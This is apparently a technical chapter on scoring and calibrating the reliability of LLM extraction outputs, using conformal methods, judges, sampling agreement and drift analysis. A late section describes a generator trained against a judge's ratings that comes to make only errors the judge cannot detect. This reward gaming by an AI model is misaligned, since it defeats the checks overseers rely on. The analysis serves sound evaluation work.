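The comparison could have been more favorable to the ordinary judge. Its prompt came from a well-known method for grading chatbots and asked about helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy, while CONSTRUCT's prompts focus on finding mistakes and tell the model to be strict. Running an ordinary judge five times with one prompt of that kind would show how much of CONSTRUCT's advantage comes from combining different prompts. The researchers also seem to have chosen the five prompts using the same four datasets they tested on, so the advantage could be smaller on new documents.

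They created new data because they found many errors in the reference answers of every public benchmark they examined. In one benchmark, an examination date appears as a person's date of birth. If such labels were in a calibration set, correct records would count as wrong and the system would abstain more than it needs to.

CONSTRUCT correctly gives the vendor in the Brightstone record a high score (0.99) and gives low scores to the wrong total (0.16) and the impossible date (0.03), on a scale where 1 is trustworthy. A simple date check would also have caught the impossible date, but finding the wrong total required comparing it with the source.

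The accuracies in Cleanlab's own benchmark don't support its article's suggestion that reviewing the least trustworthy 1–5% of outputs could allow accurate automation of the rest. The best result on any dataset was 77% of documents entirely correct. Even if the score ranked every incorrect document below every correct one, a person would have to review 18% of documents to bring the joint error rate down to 5%. With the worst result, 26%, a person would have to review 69%.

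## Which signal catches which errors, and does combining them help?

Researchers usually compare log-probabilities and judge ratings with sampling agreement, which measures how closely several outputs for the same input agree in meaning. The match counts in the 2024 test and the answer frequencies that Su and colleagues used are simple versions of sampling agreement.

### Measuring agreement

For a field with one right answer, such as an invoice total, the simplest measure is the exact match rate, the share of extra outputs identical to the released one. Two free-text answers can agree even if their wording differs. Bouchard and Chauhan describe several measures that use a natural language inference model, a classifier that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The non-contradiction score, for example, is 1 minus the average probability that the released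 answer and an extra answer contradict each other.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024, treats all the outputs alike. The software puts outputs in the same group if they entail each other, then computes

SE = −Σ_C P(C) log P(C),

where P(C) is the share of outputs in group C. The result is 0 if all the outputs mean the same thing and log 10, or 2.30, if ten outputs all differ.

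In the earlier example with six readings of 1,280 and four of 1,180, the semantic entropy is 0.67 whichever total the company releases. The exact match rate is 5/9 for a record with 1,280 and 3/9 for one with 1,180. Semantic entropy therefore measures the model's uncertainty about the invoice, not the support for a particular record. The difference matters if the company releases the first reading, but hardly matters if it always releases the most common one.

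Bouchard and Chauhan found that the agreement scores based on entailment performed best. Each additional sample helped less than the one before, and no agreement score worked well when the outputs barely varied.

The table compares agreement with the other three signals.

| Signal | Access needed | Cost | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probabilities | An interface that returns them, or an open model | Almost none | Hesitation over a decisive token, such as a smudged digit | Errors with high probability; doubts that the model settled in hidden reasoning |
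| Judge's rating | The record and the invoice | One or more model calls | Conflicts with the invoice or the instructions, even if the extractor always makes them | Errors the judge shares; errors that the page can't reveal |
| Schema validity | The record and a set of rules | Almost none | Missing fields, wrong types, impossible values | Plausible wrong values |
| Sampling agreement | Repeated runs of the extractor | Often 5 to 15 extra runs | Errors that change from run to run, including those from hidden reasoning | Errors that recur in every run |

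### Sorting errors by repetition and confidence

Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, classified errors by whether the model repeats them when asked again and how confident it is in them. The four letters of the name stand for four kinds of error:

- drift: a different wrong answer each time, with high confidence;
- entrenched: the same wrong answer each time, with high confidence;
- confabulation: a different wrong answer each time, with low confidence;
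- knotted: the same wrong answer each time, with low confidence.

Agreement should catch drift and confabulation, and token probabilities should catch knotted errors and confabulation. Only a judge should be able to catch entrenched errors.

Chauhan tested this with Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 500 questions from each of four sets: TriviaQA (trivia), PopQA (people and things of varying fame), HaluEval (questions intended to provoke made-up answers) and SelfAware (questions with no known answer). Of the fifteen scores tested, six measure agreement among five sampled answers per question, five use token probabilities, and four come from judges. The judges were the three tested models and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chauhan computed the scores with the Python package that *UQLM* (2025) describes.

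The table gives the AUROC of the best score of each type.

| Questions | Model | Correct answers | Agreement | Token probabilities | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 59% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 80% | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| HaluEval | Llama-3-8B | 18% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| HaluEval | GPT-4o | 30% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
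| HaluEval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| PopQA | Llama-3-8B | 38% | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| PopQA | GPT-4o | 70% | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| PopQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| SelfAware | Llama-3-8B | 7% | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SelfAware | GPT-4o | 9% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| SelfAware | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

No signal was best everywhere. Most differences between signals are smaller than the margins of error, which are often 0.04 to 0.08. The figures are also slightly too high, because Chauhan picked the best score of each type on the same questions used to evaluate it.

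GPT-4o got 20% of the TriviaQA questions wrong, the same base error rate as the invoice extractor. At that rate, a system with an AUROC of 0.65 would have to abstain on about 59% of questions to keep the joint error rate at 5%, if its scores follow the normal assumption. Chauhan attributes the drop in AUROC from Llama to GPT-4o on TriviaQA to a shift toward entrenched errors in the larger models. But on PopQA, agreement and token probabilities worked better with GPT-4o than with Llama, so the shift isn't general.

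On SelfAware, every type of score was close to chance, though P(True) did much worse with GPT-4o (AUROC 0.33). The labels may be part of the problem. An answer counted as right only if it contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or "no definitive answer", so a sensible discussion of an open question that lacked such a phrase would count as a fabrication.

Chauhan recommends identifying unanswerable questions before scoring. In the invoice system, this could mean checking that the page is an invoice and shows a total.

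### Why confident, repeated errors need a judge

Token probabilities and agreement between samples both describe the extractor's own distribution of answers. If the extractor gives the net amount a probability of 0.98 as the total, the log-probability is close to 0 and about 98 of 100 samples contain the net amount. Drawing more samples only makes the estimate of 0.98 more precise. Whether the net amount is correct depends on the invoice and the company's instructions, so finding out requires checking the record against both.

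An independent judge can do this, but a judge that shares the extractor's misconception will approve the error. On TriviaQA, each of the three models was worse at judging its own answers than the other three judges were. Model strength alone doesn't explain this. Llama-3-8B answers far fewer PopQA questions correctly than GPT-4o, yet its ratings of GPT-4o's answers had an AUROC of 0.74, while GPT-4o's own ratings had 0.64. On HaluEval, though, GPT-4o was the best judge of its own answers by a small margin.

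### How much follows from the definitions

Some of the predictions in Chauhan's study are true by definition. An error counts as entrenched if its agreement and confidence scores are both above their thresholds, so both signals necessarily miss it. The definitions also mean that the two signals can disagree only on drift and knotted errors, as Chauhan acknowledges. The data can show only how common each kind of error is and whether a judge catches it.

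The two properties aren't independent either. If five sampled answers all differ, their probabilities add up to at most 1, so they average at most 0.2. A short answer therefore can't both change with every sample and have a high total probability, unless hidden reasoning comes before it. Errors can still count as drift because the confidence scores measured something other than total probability, such as the average over an answer's tokens. In 7 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the confidence score was P(True), which is closer to a self-judgment.

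We can calculate from the paper's figures how many of Llama-3-8B's 205 wrong answers on TriviaQA the judge, GPT-4o, caught in each group.

| Kind of error | Wrong answers | Caught by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 119 | 100 |
| Drift | 23 | 16 |
| Knotted | 28 | 17 |
| Entrenched | 35 | 4 |

The judge caught most of the errors that at least one other signal caught, but only 4 of the 35 that both other signals missed. A system that withheld every answer flagged by any of the three signals would still release 31 errors in 500 questions, or 6.2%.

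Some of those 31 answers may be correct. The study marked a TriviaQA answer as right only if it contained the reference answer, so a correct answer that used a different name would count as wrong even if all three signals correctly passed it. The judge also had no source document to check. A judge given the invoice could catch more entrenched errors.

For Llama on PopQA, the judge and the agreement score disagreed on about 90 of the 308 wrong answers. In 72% of these cases the model had repeated its answer, so the judge caught errors that agreement missed, as predicted. For GPT-4o on the same questions, 70% of the disagreements were instead confabulations, which the agreement score flags by definition, so the judge had missed them. Chauhan nevertheless describes them as cases where agreement can't help and a judge can.

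A second test looked at certain kinds of question. Chauhan expected questions about famous subjects to produce entrenched errors, and 87% of Llama's answers to them were repeated and confident. But the test's figures include correct answers, which also tend to be repeated and confident, and models know more about famous subjects.

The SelfAware result has a different problem, which is that the agreement score was the same for every answer. The score for both models was exact match, which Chauhan reports as 0 throughout because no two texts were identical. The automatically chosen threshold then put every answer on the "repeated" side. About 72% of GPT-4o's answers and 71% of Gemini's counted as entrenched, which should mean that the model repeated them, but these figures show only how many answers had high token confidence.

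### Do combined scores work better?

In the first version of Bouchard and Chauhan's comparison, published in April 2025, judges did much worse than the other signals. With Gemini 1.0 Pro on the arithmetic set SVAMP, the score based on semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88, while the best judge had 0.51. The judges were Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5, and they could answer only "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". The revised version, published later that year, covers four models and has judges rate answers from 0 to 100. It also reports that the more accurate a model is on a question set, the better it tends to judge other models' answers there, which helps explain why the older judges did badly.

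The combined score in this comparison is a weighted average of the individual scores, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The user tunes the weights on graded answers. Bouchard and Chauhan report that the combination had a higher AUROC than the best individual score in 18 of 24 cases and a higher F1 in 16 of 24.

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, August 2026) is a larger study that trained classifiers to predict errors from the individual scores. The classifiers were logistic regression, two methods based on decision trees, and the earlier weighted average. The study used two Gemini 2.5 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on nine datasets covering short answers, long texts and code. For long texts, the classifiers rated individual claims. Each result is an average over 25 random splits, with 70% of cases available for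 training and 30% for testing.

The best combination beat the best individual score in 30 of 32 settings. Combining scores began to help at about 100 labeled cases, and logistic regression usually needed 200 to 300 to reach its full performance. For short answers, Chauhan and colleagues also restricted which scores the classifier could use. The table averages their results over 20 combinations of model and dataset.

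| Scores available | Wins over the best single score | Average AUROC of the best combination | Average gain over the best single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of one output | 11 of 20 | 0.73 | 0.007 |
| Scores that need no token probabilities | 19 of 20 | 0.79 | 0.028 |
| All scores | 18 of 20 | 0.82 | 0.031 |

Combining six scores that all come from the same token probabilities adds little, since they contain much the same information. Chauhan and colleagues call combinations without token probabilities nearly as effective as the full set. But the difference between the two (0.79 and 0.82) is as large as the average gain from combining all the scores.

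Under the normal assumption, raising the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.82 would lower the invoice company's abstention rate from about 41% to 37%. The largest gain from using all the scores, about twice the average, was from 0.83 to 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of math problems.

The comparison is generous to both the individual scores and the combinations, because the researchers chose the best individual score on the test data, as they acknowledge, and seem to have chosen the best of the four combinations in the same way. Some small differences must be noise. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, the best of all the scores had an AUROC of 0.818, but the best of those that need no token probabilities had 0.828, which is impossible if both figures come from the same cases.

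Chauhan and colleagues also trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on a related one, such as another set of math problems. The combination beat the best individual score in 23 of 28 settings, tied in 2 and lost in 3. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than when it was trained on the target dataset. These results concern only how well the scores rank answers, so a company that borrows a trained score from a similar task still has to calibrate the threshold on its own records.

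Chauhan is an author of all three studies, which all use scores from software that he and Bouchard helped develop, so they aren't fully independent evidence. But Chauhan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bakman and colleagues in which linear combinations also beat the best single score with about 100 labeled cases.

None of the three studies measures schema validity or tests data extraction. Goh and Mueller tested extracted records, but their CONSTRUCT score combines several judge prompts and doesn't include schema validation.

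### One score from three signals

The conformal guarantee holds for any fixed scoring rule, including one that combines several signals. The simplest way to include the schema is to give invalid records an infinite score and rank the valid ones by the other signals. Invalid records stay in the calibration set, but under conformal risk control they never count as released errors, so the whole 5% allowance is available for valid records.

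If the company calibrates the threshold on correct records alone and too many of them fail validation, the threshold is infinite and the system flags nothing, as it does when validity is the only score. Withholding the invalid records anyway could push false alarms above the 5% limit, so the company should convert harmless format differences before validation.

For the valid records, the company can fit a logistic regression, which estimates the log-odds of an error:

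log(p/(1−p)) = b₀ + b₁a + b₂j,

where p is the probability that the record is wrong. Here a is the negative logarithm of the lowest token probability in the field values, and j is 5 minus the judge's weighted mean grade. The right-hand side can serve directly as the nonconformity score, since only the order matters.

Suppose the fitted weights are b₀ = −4, b₁ = 5 and b₂ = 1.2, and calibration gives a threshold of −1.5. These numbers and the records in the table are invented for illustration.

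| Record | Lowest token probability | Judge's mean grade | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.98 | 4.7 | −3.5 | Released |
| Net amount recorded as the total | 0.98 | 2.5 | −0.9 | Withheld |
| Smudged 3 read as an 8 | 0.55 | 4.6 | −0.5 | Withheld |
| Date of 31 February | 0.97 | 4.5 | Infinite | Withheld |

Each wrong record looks suspicious on a different signal. Token probabilities can't distinguish the record with the net amount from the correct one, and the judge barely lowers its rating for the record with the smudged digit.

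Suppose the company reduces the judge's rating and the log-probability each to "good" or "bad". The counts below, also invented, show the effect on abstention for 1,000 records.

| Group | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, both signals good | 690 | 25 |
| Valid, only the log-probability bad | 70 | 55 |
| Valid, only the judge's rating bad | 35 | 40 |
| Valid, both signals bad | 5 | 40 |
| Invalid | 0 | 40 |

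The company can release 50 wrong records. With validation and the judge alone, 80 errors would pass, so it has to break ties at random and abstain on about 48% of invoices. With validation and log-probabilities alone, 65 errors would pass, and abstention is about 39%. With all three signals, the company can release the whole first group, which contains only 25 errors, and about 45% of the second. Abstention falls to 23%. (These figures ignore the small correction for the size of the calibration set.)

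If the company skipped schema validation and the 40 invalid records scored well on both other signals, the first group would contain 65 errors, too many for the company to release the whole group.

In this example, the regression only has to determine whether a bad log-probability or a bad rating is the stronger sign of an error. With the full numerical scores, it can also rank records within each group, which should lower abstention further.

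### Keeping fitting and calibration separate

Fitting the regression's weights and setting the threshold require separate sets of labeled records. A company with 1,300 labeled records could fit the weights on 300, about 60 of them wrong, and calibrate on the other 1,000. It should also choose the classifier type, judge prompts and schema rules before using the calibration set.

Using the same records to fit the scoring rule and calibrate the threshold breaks the proof, because the rule has been fitted to the calibration records but not to the new one. In an extreme case, a flexible classifier memorizes the 200 wrong records in a calibration set of 999. It scores them 1 and everything else 0, which separates right from wrong perfectly on the calibration set, so conformal risk control sets the threshold just below 1. Every new record then scores 0, and the system releases all of them, with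 a joint error rate of 20% instead of 5%.

A regression with three coefficients can't memorize hundreds of records, so the error rate would probably rise only slightly. But the regression would still separate the calibration records somewhat better than new ones, and the guarantee wouldn't cover that difference.

### Separate thresholds

The company could give each signal its own threshold and withhold a record if any signal flags it, instead of combining the signals into one score. The effect on the guarantee depends on which error rate the company wants to limit.

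False alarms add up across signals. If three signals each flag at most 5% of correct records, together they may flag up to 15%, or about 14% if their false alarms are independent. To keep the total at 5%, the company can allow each signal 1.67%, but that raises every threshold, so each signal catches fewer errors. Setting thresholds at 1.67% also requires at least 59 correct calibration records, compared with 19 for a single threshold at 5%.

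This is wasteful if the signals often flag the same correct records. The company can instead rank each record on every signal against a separate set of records, use its most suspicious rank as a single score, and calibrate that score once at 5%.

A wrong record is released only if it passes all three thresholds. If each threshold alone would keep the joint error rate at 5%, using all three keeps it at or below 5%. The actual rate may be far lower, in which case the company withholds more correct records than it needs to. If the company instead released every record that passed at least one threshold, the joint error rate could reach 15%, the sum of the three separate rates.

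In Chauhan's figures for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, combining two scores would catch more errors but also withhold more correct answers. The agreement score flagged 142 of the 205 wrong answers and 58 of the 295 correct ones, and P(True) flagged 147 wrong answers and 64 correct ones. Withholding an answer when either score flags it would catch 170 wrong answers but also withhold 93 correct ones.

The company can avoid the waste by using the fitting data to set how the thresholds relate to each other, then loosening them together with a single setting, λ. A looser setting releases every record that a stricter one does, so conformal risk control can calibrate λ. If the company instead searches the calibration set for the best combination of three independent thresholds, the guarantee from conformal risk control no longer applies, and the company needs Learn then Test.

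### Training the score to withhold less

Logistic regression is fitted to give accurate error probabilities over all records, but the company mainly wants to release as many correct records as possible at its 5% limit. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, train a score directly for a similar goal. They build on Mohri and Hashimoto's method, which removes doubtful claims from a response, and look for the score that keeps the most claims.

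Their score is a linear combination of four others: how often a claim recurs in other samples, the model's rating of its own claim, a score based on the order of the claims, and the token probability of a one-token self-evaluation. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to increase the number of retained claims.

This is harder than fitting a regression for two reasons. First, the number of retained claims changes in jumps, so Cherian and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. Second, changing the weights also changes the calibration scores and therefore the threshold. In ordinary split conformal prediction, the threshold is the score of one calibration case, so it changes exactly as that score does. Cherian and colleagues instead use a threshold that varies with features such as response length. A few calibration cases determine this threshold, and solving a small system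 of linear equations shows how it changes with the weights.

They tested the method on GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions. They trained the score on 1,421 responses and randomly split the rest into calibration and test data 100 times. With a guaranteed 90% probability that a response contained no unsupported claim, the trained score kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% for Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score.

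The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of this kind of training from the benefit of using four signals instead of one. A logistic regression on the same four scores might have achieved much of the gain. The guarantee is relative to GPT-3.5's verdicts on whether a reference answer supported each claim, and language models wrote many of those reference answers.

Even the trained score removed 61% of claims, so a second method relaxes the guarantee for difficult responses. It aims to keep at least 70% of each response and reports a probability that what remains has no unsupported claims. The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the observed rates. An invoice company with a fixed 5% limit couldn't release records on that basis.

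Training a score this way can also hide errors in a minority of cases. In a simulation by Cherian and colleagues, an earlier training method that enforced only the average guarantee produced shorter prediction intervals, but they often missed the true value where the data varied most. In the invoice system, such a score might release more printed records by concentrating its errors on handwritten ones. Cherian and colleagues reduce this risk by enforcing the guarantee across chosen features or groups during training, so the company would have to include handwriting among them.

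## When does a calibrated score stop keeping its promise?

A company that calibrates in January and keeps the same threshold all year assumes that December's records are exchangeable with January's. The rank proof depends on this assumption, and an ordinary software update can make it false.

Suppose the threshold initially released 25% of wrong records. With a base error rate of 20%, the joint error rate was 5%, the company's limit. The provider then updates the extractor. It still gets 20% of records wrong, but with higher confidence, so 40% of wrong records now score below the old threshold and are released. The joint error rate rises to 8%.

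The clerk has no way to notice this. If the system releases 70% of correct records throughout, the number of wrong records the clerk receives per 1,000 invoices falls from 150 to 120, while the number of correct ones stays at 240. The other 30 wrong records now go into the accounts, but the extractor seems to have improved because the clerk's pile is smaller and contains fewer errors.

Someone has to check released records to find the errors. The error rate in released records has risen from 8.2% (50 of 610) to 12.5% (80 of 640). Checking a random sample of about 290 of them would detect a rise of this size four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

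### New kinds of input

A supplier may introduce a layout that prints the net amount in bold below the gross amount. If the extractor copies the bold figure with high confidence, neither log-probabilities nor sampling agreement will reveal the error, and calibration on older layouts would not have revealed it either.

In *SConU*, Wang and colleagues calibrated prediction sets on one exam subject and tested them on another, with a limit of 28% on the share of sets that miss the right answer. They used up to 500 questions from each of 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. Llama-3.1-8B answered each question 50 times, and the score came from how often each option appeared. With calibration on psychology, the miss rate exceeded the limit for most other subjects and was 83% for math.

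One remedy is to screen out unfamiliar questions before building a prediction set. The system computes the entropy of the sampled answers and its conformal p-value relative to the calibration questions. If the p-value is too low, the system declines to answer. After screening, the error rate for math fell to 15%.

That 15% covers only the questions that passed the screen, so it could come from answering very few questions. Wang and colleagues set the screen's significance level equal to the error limit, so with a limit of 28%, the screen may reject up to 28% of ordinary questions. The screen measures only uncertainty, so a question passes if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. They acknowledge that two questions can have equally spread-out samples even when the answers are mostly right for one and mostly wrong for the other.

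The violations reported within a single subject are less convincing. One model's average error on health questions was 10.2%, against a limit of 10%, and it varied by almost 3 points between random splits.

### A changed generator or changed settings

A model's probabilities can change even when the model stays the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small open models on four multiple-choice and classification tasks, using 12 combinations of temperature (from 0.5 to 2) and numerical precision of the weights (16, 8 or 4 bits). Operators often lower the precision to save memory.

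On MMLU-Pro, the models were tested at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, with a coverage target of 90%. When calibration used the same settings, the prediction sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. Coverage averaged 63.9% across the other 11 combinations of calibration settings, with a low of 50.8%. The questions and the trained models were the same throughout.

Low temperatures caused most of the failures, and low precision made them worse. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the likelier reading, which may explain the temperature failures. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two readings of a digit, halving the temperature squares both numbers and rescales them to 0.84 and 0.16. The negative log-probability of the first reading falls from 0.36 to 0.17. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would now accept a misread digit that it used to withhold,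 provided the interface reports probabilities after applying the temperature.

The size of the effect differed between models and datasets, and some mismatches made coverage too high instead of too low, so an engineer can't correct for a new setting with a fixed margin. Doula and Mühlhäuser propose calibrating under every setting that might occur and using the most cautious threshold. This protects each setting separately but makes the prediction sets larger. With the strictest threshold, the invoice system would abstain more often.

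### An updated judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common expectation that newer judges are harsher, using three pairs of open models, each an older and a newer version from one family. The judges rated research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions. The table gives the results for 220 proposals (300 for Mistral), except for the last column, which compares 12 sound proposals with 12 flawed ones. Shifts and gaps are in standard deviations of the ratings.

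| Update | Shift in the average rating | Share of the top 30% that changed | Pairs with tied ratings | Gap between sound and flawed proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% | 1.88, then 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly zero | 39% | 26% | 1.00, then 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% | 0.73, then 0.24 |

Two of the three new judges were more lenient. If the threshold stays the same, a more lenient judge lets more errors through, and a harsher one sends more correct records to the clerk. Keeping the old threshold could break the guarantee even when the new judge is much better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones, as the new Qwen and Gemma judges were.

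The new version of Mistral instead gave 93% of the proposals the same rating, although it still wrote a specific justification for each one. Its ratings did not collapse this way on code reviews. A company that checked only the average rating would have missed the collapse on proposals.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) supports the same conclusion for essay grading. Each of the five version changes it examined made grading either harsher or more lenient, and the direction varied even among one provider's models.

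Zhang and Yang recommend adjusting the scale if only the new judge's average rating moved, rating everything again if the order changed, and not using the new judge if its ratings have collapsed. They propose an audit of about 200 judge calls to tell these cases apart. They chose the audit's cutoffs after seeing some of their data, although it then gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of commercial models.

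To handle either of the first two cases in a conformal system, the company has the new judge rate the old calibration records and recomputes the threshold. The records haven't changed, so their existing correctness labels still apply. If the ratings have collapsed, the new threshold is still valid, but tied ratings may force the system to withhold nearly everything.

Some companies also use a strong judge in place of human checks to monitor their error rate. An alarm could then mean that the extractor got worse or that the judge changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) separates the two with an anchor set of human-labeled cases that the judge rates again at intervals. The cases never change, so a consistent shift in their ratings must come from the judge.

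### A changed prompt or schema

Rewording a prompt can have the same effect as changing the model. When Zhang and Yang paraphrased the instructions for the new Mistral judge, the standard deviation of its ratings rose from 0.31 to 0.53, but the same paraphrase made no difference to the old version. Switching between two prompts that were interchangeable on one judge may therefore require recalibration on the next.

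A new schema can change what counts as an error. Suppose each of the three invoice fields is wrong 7.2% of the time, independently, which gives the extractor's 20% base error rate. If the company adds a purchase-order number that is equally hard to read, the base error rate rises to 26%. Even if the threshold still releases a quarter of wrong records, the joint error rate is 6.4%. The extra tokens also raise any score that sums negative log-probabilities, which pushes some correct records over the threshold.

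### Picking the best of several outputs

If the company calibrated on single records, running the extractor several times and keeping the record with the best score breaks the guarantee. The released record was chosen for its score, while the calibration records were scored without any such selection.

Suppose the extractor misreads the same 20% of invoices every time, but its scores vary independently between runs, and each wrong record has a 25% chance of passing on any one run. Over four runs, the chance that a wrong record passes at least once is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, which raises the joint error rate from 5% to 13.7%. In practice, scores from repeated runs are correlated, so the increase would be smaller.

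As with retries after failed validation, the company can restore the guarantee by running the whole procedure on every calibration invoice and scoring the selected output. The score may still separate correct outputs from incorrect ones less well than before, because selection favors errors that the score fails to detect. Selecting the output with one signal and setting the threshold on another would reduce this problem.

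### Training the generator against the score

Training has a similar effect, but the change is permanent. Suppose that for every invoice the extractor produces a correct record with probability 80%, an error the judge detects with probability 12%, and an error the judge rates as highly as a correct record with probability 8%. If the developer then trains the extractor using the judge's rating as the reward, the detectable errors disappear, and the other two outcomes grow in proportion to 91% and 9%.

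Training has more than halved the base error rate, but the judge can't detect any of the errors that remain. To meet the 5% limit, the system has to withhold 45% of records at random. Before training, it would have withheld the 12% with bad ratings and three-eighths of the rest, which is also 45%. Training therefore hasn't reduced abstention, and if the company keeps the old rule, the joint error rate rises to 5.7%. Training could also produce new kinds of error that the judge rates highly, which would be worse.

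Hennhöfer and colleagues state the general requirement that the scoring rule stay fixed and not adapt to the calibration cases or the new ones. That requirement isn't enough here, because the outputs adapt to the fixed rule. Zhang and Yang cite Gao and colleagues (2023), among others, as showing that optimization can exploit an imperfect measure of quality. In their own test, six rounds of revision against a judge produced no moderate or large effect specific to that judge, but training applies far more optimization pressure.

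People outside the company can adapt too. Someone who profits from wrong totals has a reason to submit pages that the system confidently misreads, and to keep submitting the kinds that get through. The new records then depend on the system's earlier decisions, so they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set.

New kinds of input can make any score less reliable, although ratings from a judge that reads the page may be less affected than the other scores. The table lists the other changes most likely to make each score less reliable.

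| Signal | Most damaging changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Token log-probabilities | New generator, temperature or numerical precision; turning on constrained decoding | The same record gets a different score |
| Judge's rating | New judge or judge prompt; training on the judge's ratings | Ratings shift, change order or bunch together; undetected errors become more common |
| Schema validity | New schema; turning on constrained decoding | Failures appear or disappear without a matching change in correctness |
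| Sampling agreement | New generator, temperature or number of samples | The same error recurs more or less often |

### One average, several document types

As with false alarms, the joint error rate can meet its limit overall but exceed it for one type of document. For example, a system might process 900 printed invoices and 100 handwritten ones. If it releases errors on 4% of the printed invoices (36) and 14% of the handwritten ones (14), the joint error rate is 5%. A change in the mix of documents can also raise the overall rate. If handwritten invoices grow to 30% of the total, it becomes 7%, even though the error rate for each type stays the same.

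Calibrating each type separately solves both problems. When each type has a joint error rate of at most 5%, so does any mixture of them. Each type needs at least 19 labeled records at this limit, and several hundred for a stable threshold. Collecting 999 handwritten records from a random sample would mean going through nearly 10,000 invoices, so the company would do better to select handwritten ones for checking. It also has to define the types in advance and recognize them from the page.

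Rubashevskii and colleagues tried to get similar results without labeled types, using the predicted thresholds that brought inventions and landmarks closer to the target. An embedding model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, and a small neural network learns to use those numbers to predict the threshold for removing doubtful claims. Calibrating one overall cutoff on separate data preserves the overall guarantee, however poor the predictions are.

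The test covered eight categories with 300 answers each. The target was for 80% of answers to contain no false claims. The table shows the categories that were furthest from the target under a single threshold, and the average distance from the target across all eight.

| Model and category | One threshold | Threshold predicted from the prompt | Separate threshold for each category |
|---|---|---|---|
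| Mistral 7B, landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% | 80.1% |
| Mistral 7B, inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| Mistral 7B, average distance | 3.60 points | 0.87 points | 0.33 points |
| Gemma 3 12B, average distance | 6.45 points | 0.85 points | 0.50 points |

The predicted thresholds recovered most of the benefit of separate calibration. They also did better than the method of Cherian and colleagues, which used the category labels and was slightly too cautious, with distances of 1.63 and 2.12 points.

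These figures are averages over 100 random splits, but a company would calibrate on only one. Within a category, the share of answers free of false claims varied between splits by about 5 to 6 points with predicted thresholds and 3 to 5 points with a single threshold. Much of this variation comes from having only about 90 test answers per category, but predicting the thresholds adds to it. The prediction step also used 30% of the data, even though Rubashevskii and colleagues had already made their dataset three times larger than the one they modelled it on.

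The predicted thresholds shifted removals to where the errors were, without removing more claims overall. In Gemma's answers about artworks, the share of claims removed rose from 81% to 89%. Both versions removed so many claims that fewer than five per answer remained on average. Only the overall guarantee is proven. The results by category are measurements and may not hold for a category missing from the training data.

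### Scores from inside the model

A different approach is to look for a score that keeps its meaning when the inputs change. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, left the conformal procedure alone and changed only the score. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and software can convert the state of each layer into token probabilities. For layer ℓ, they compute

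I_ℓ = H_ℓ(answer without the question) − H_ℓ(answer with the question),

where H_ℓ is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens at that layer. A large I_ℓ means that seeing the question made the answer much more probable. They add up I over all layers, rescale the sum to between 0 and 1 among the samples for each question, and average the result equally with the answer's frequency.

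The comparison used five open models and the MMLU-Pro subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another. The baseline was the stricter version of *SConU*, which bases its scores on the model's outputs. On average, the layer-wise score reduced the share of sets without a right answer from 14.4% to 11.9% and the size of the sets from 2.17 to 1.80 options. The gains were smaller without a change of subject. On medical exam questions, for example, Qwen-2.5-7B's error fell from 23.2% to 22.6% and the size of its sets from 1.70 to 1.63 options.

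Wang, Kuang and colleagues state that the method does not restore formal validity when the domain changes. The new score lowered the average error across pairs of subjects but did worse on a few of them, so a company whose inputs have shifted can't count on an improvement. The method also requires access to the model's internal states, which rules out most commercial models.

### Reweighting the calibration set

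If only the mix of inputs has changed, old calibration cases can still serve. Let w(x) be how much more common an input like x is now than it was at calibration. The weighted p-value of a new record is

p = (w(new) + sum of w over calibration records with scores ≥ the new score) / (w(new) + sum of w over all calibration records).

If handwritten invoices have grown from 10% to 30% of the total, each handwritten calibration record gets a weight of 3 and each printed one a weight of 0.78. The uneven weights make the set less informative, so by a standard approximation, 1,000 records are only as informative as about 690 equally weighted ones.

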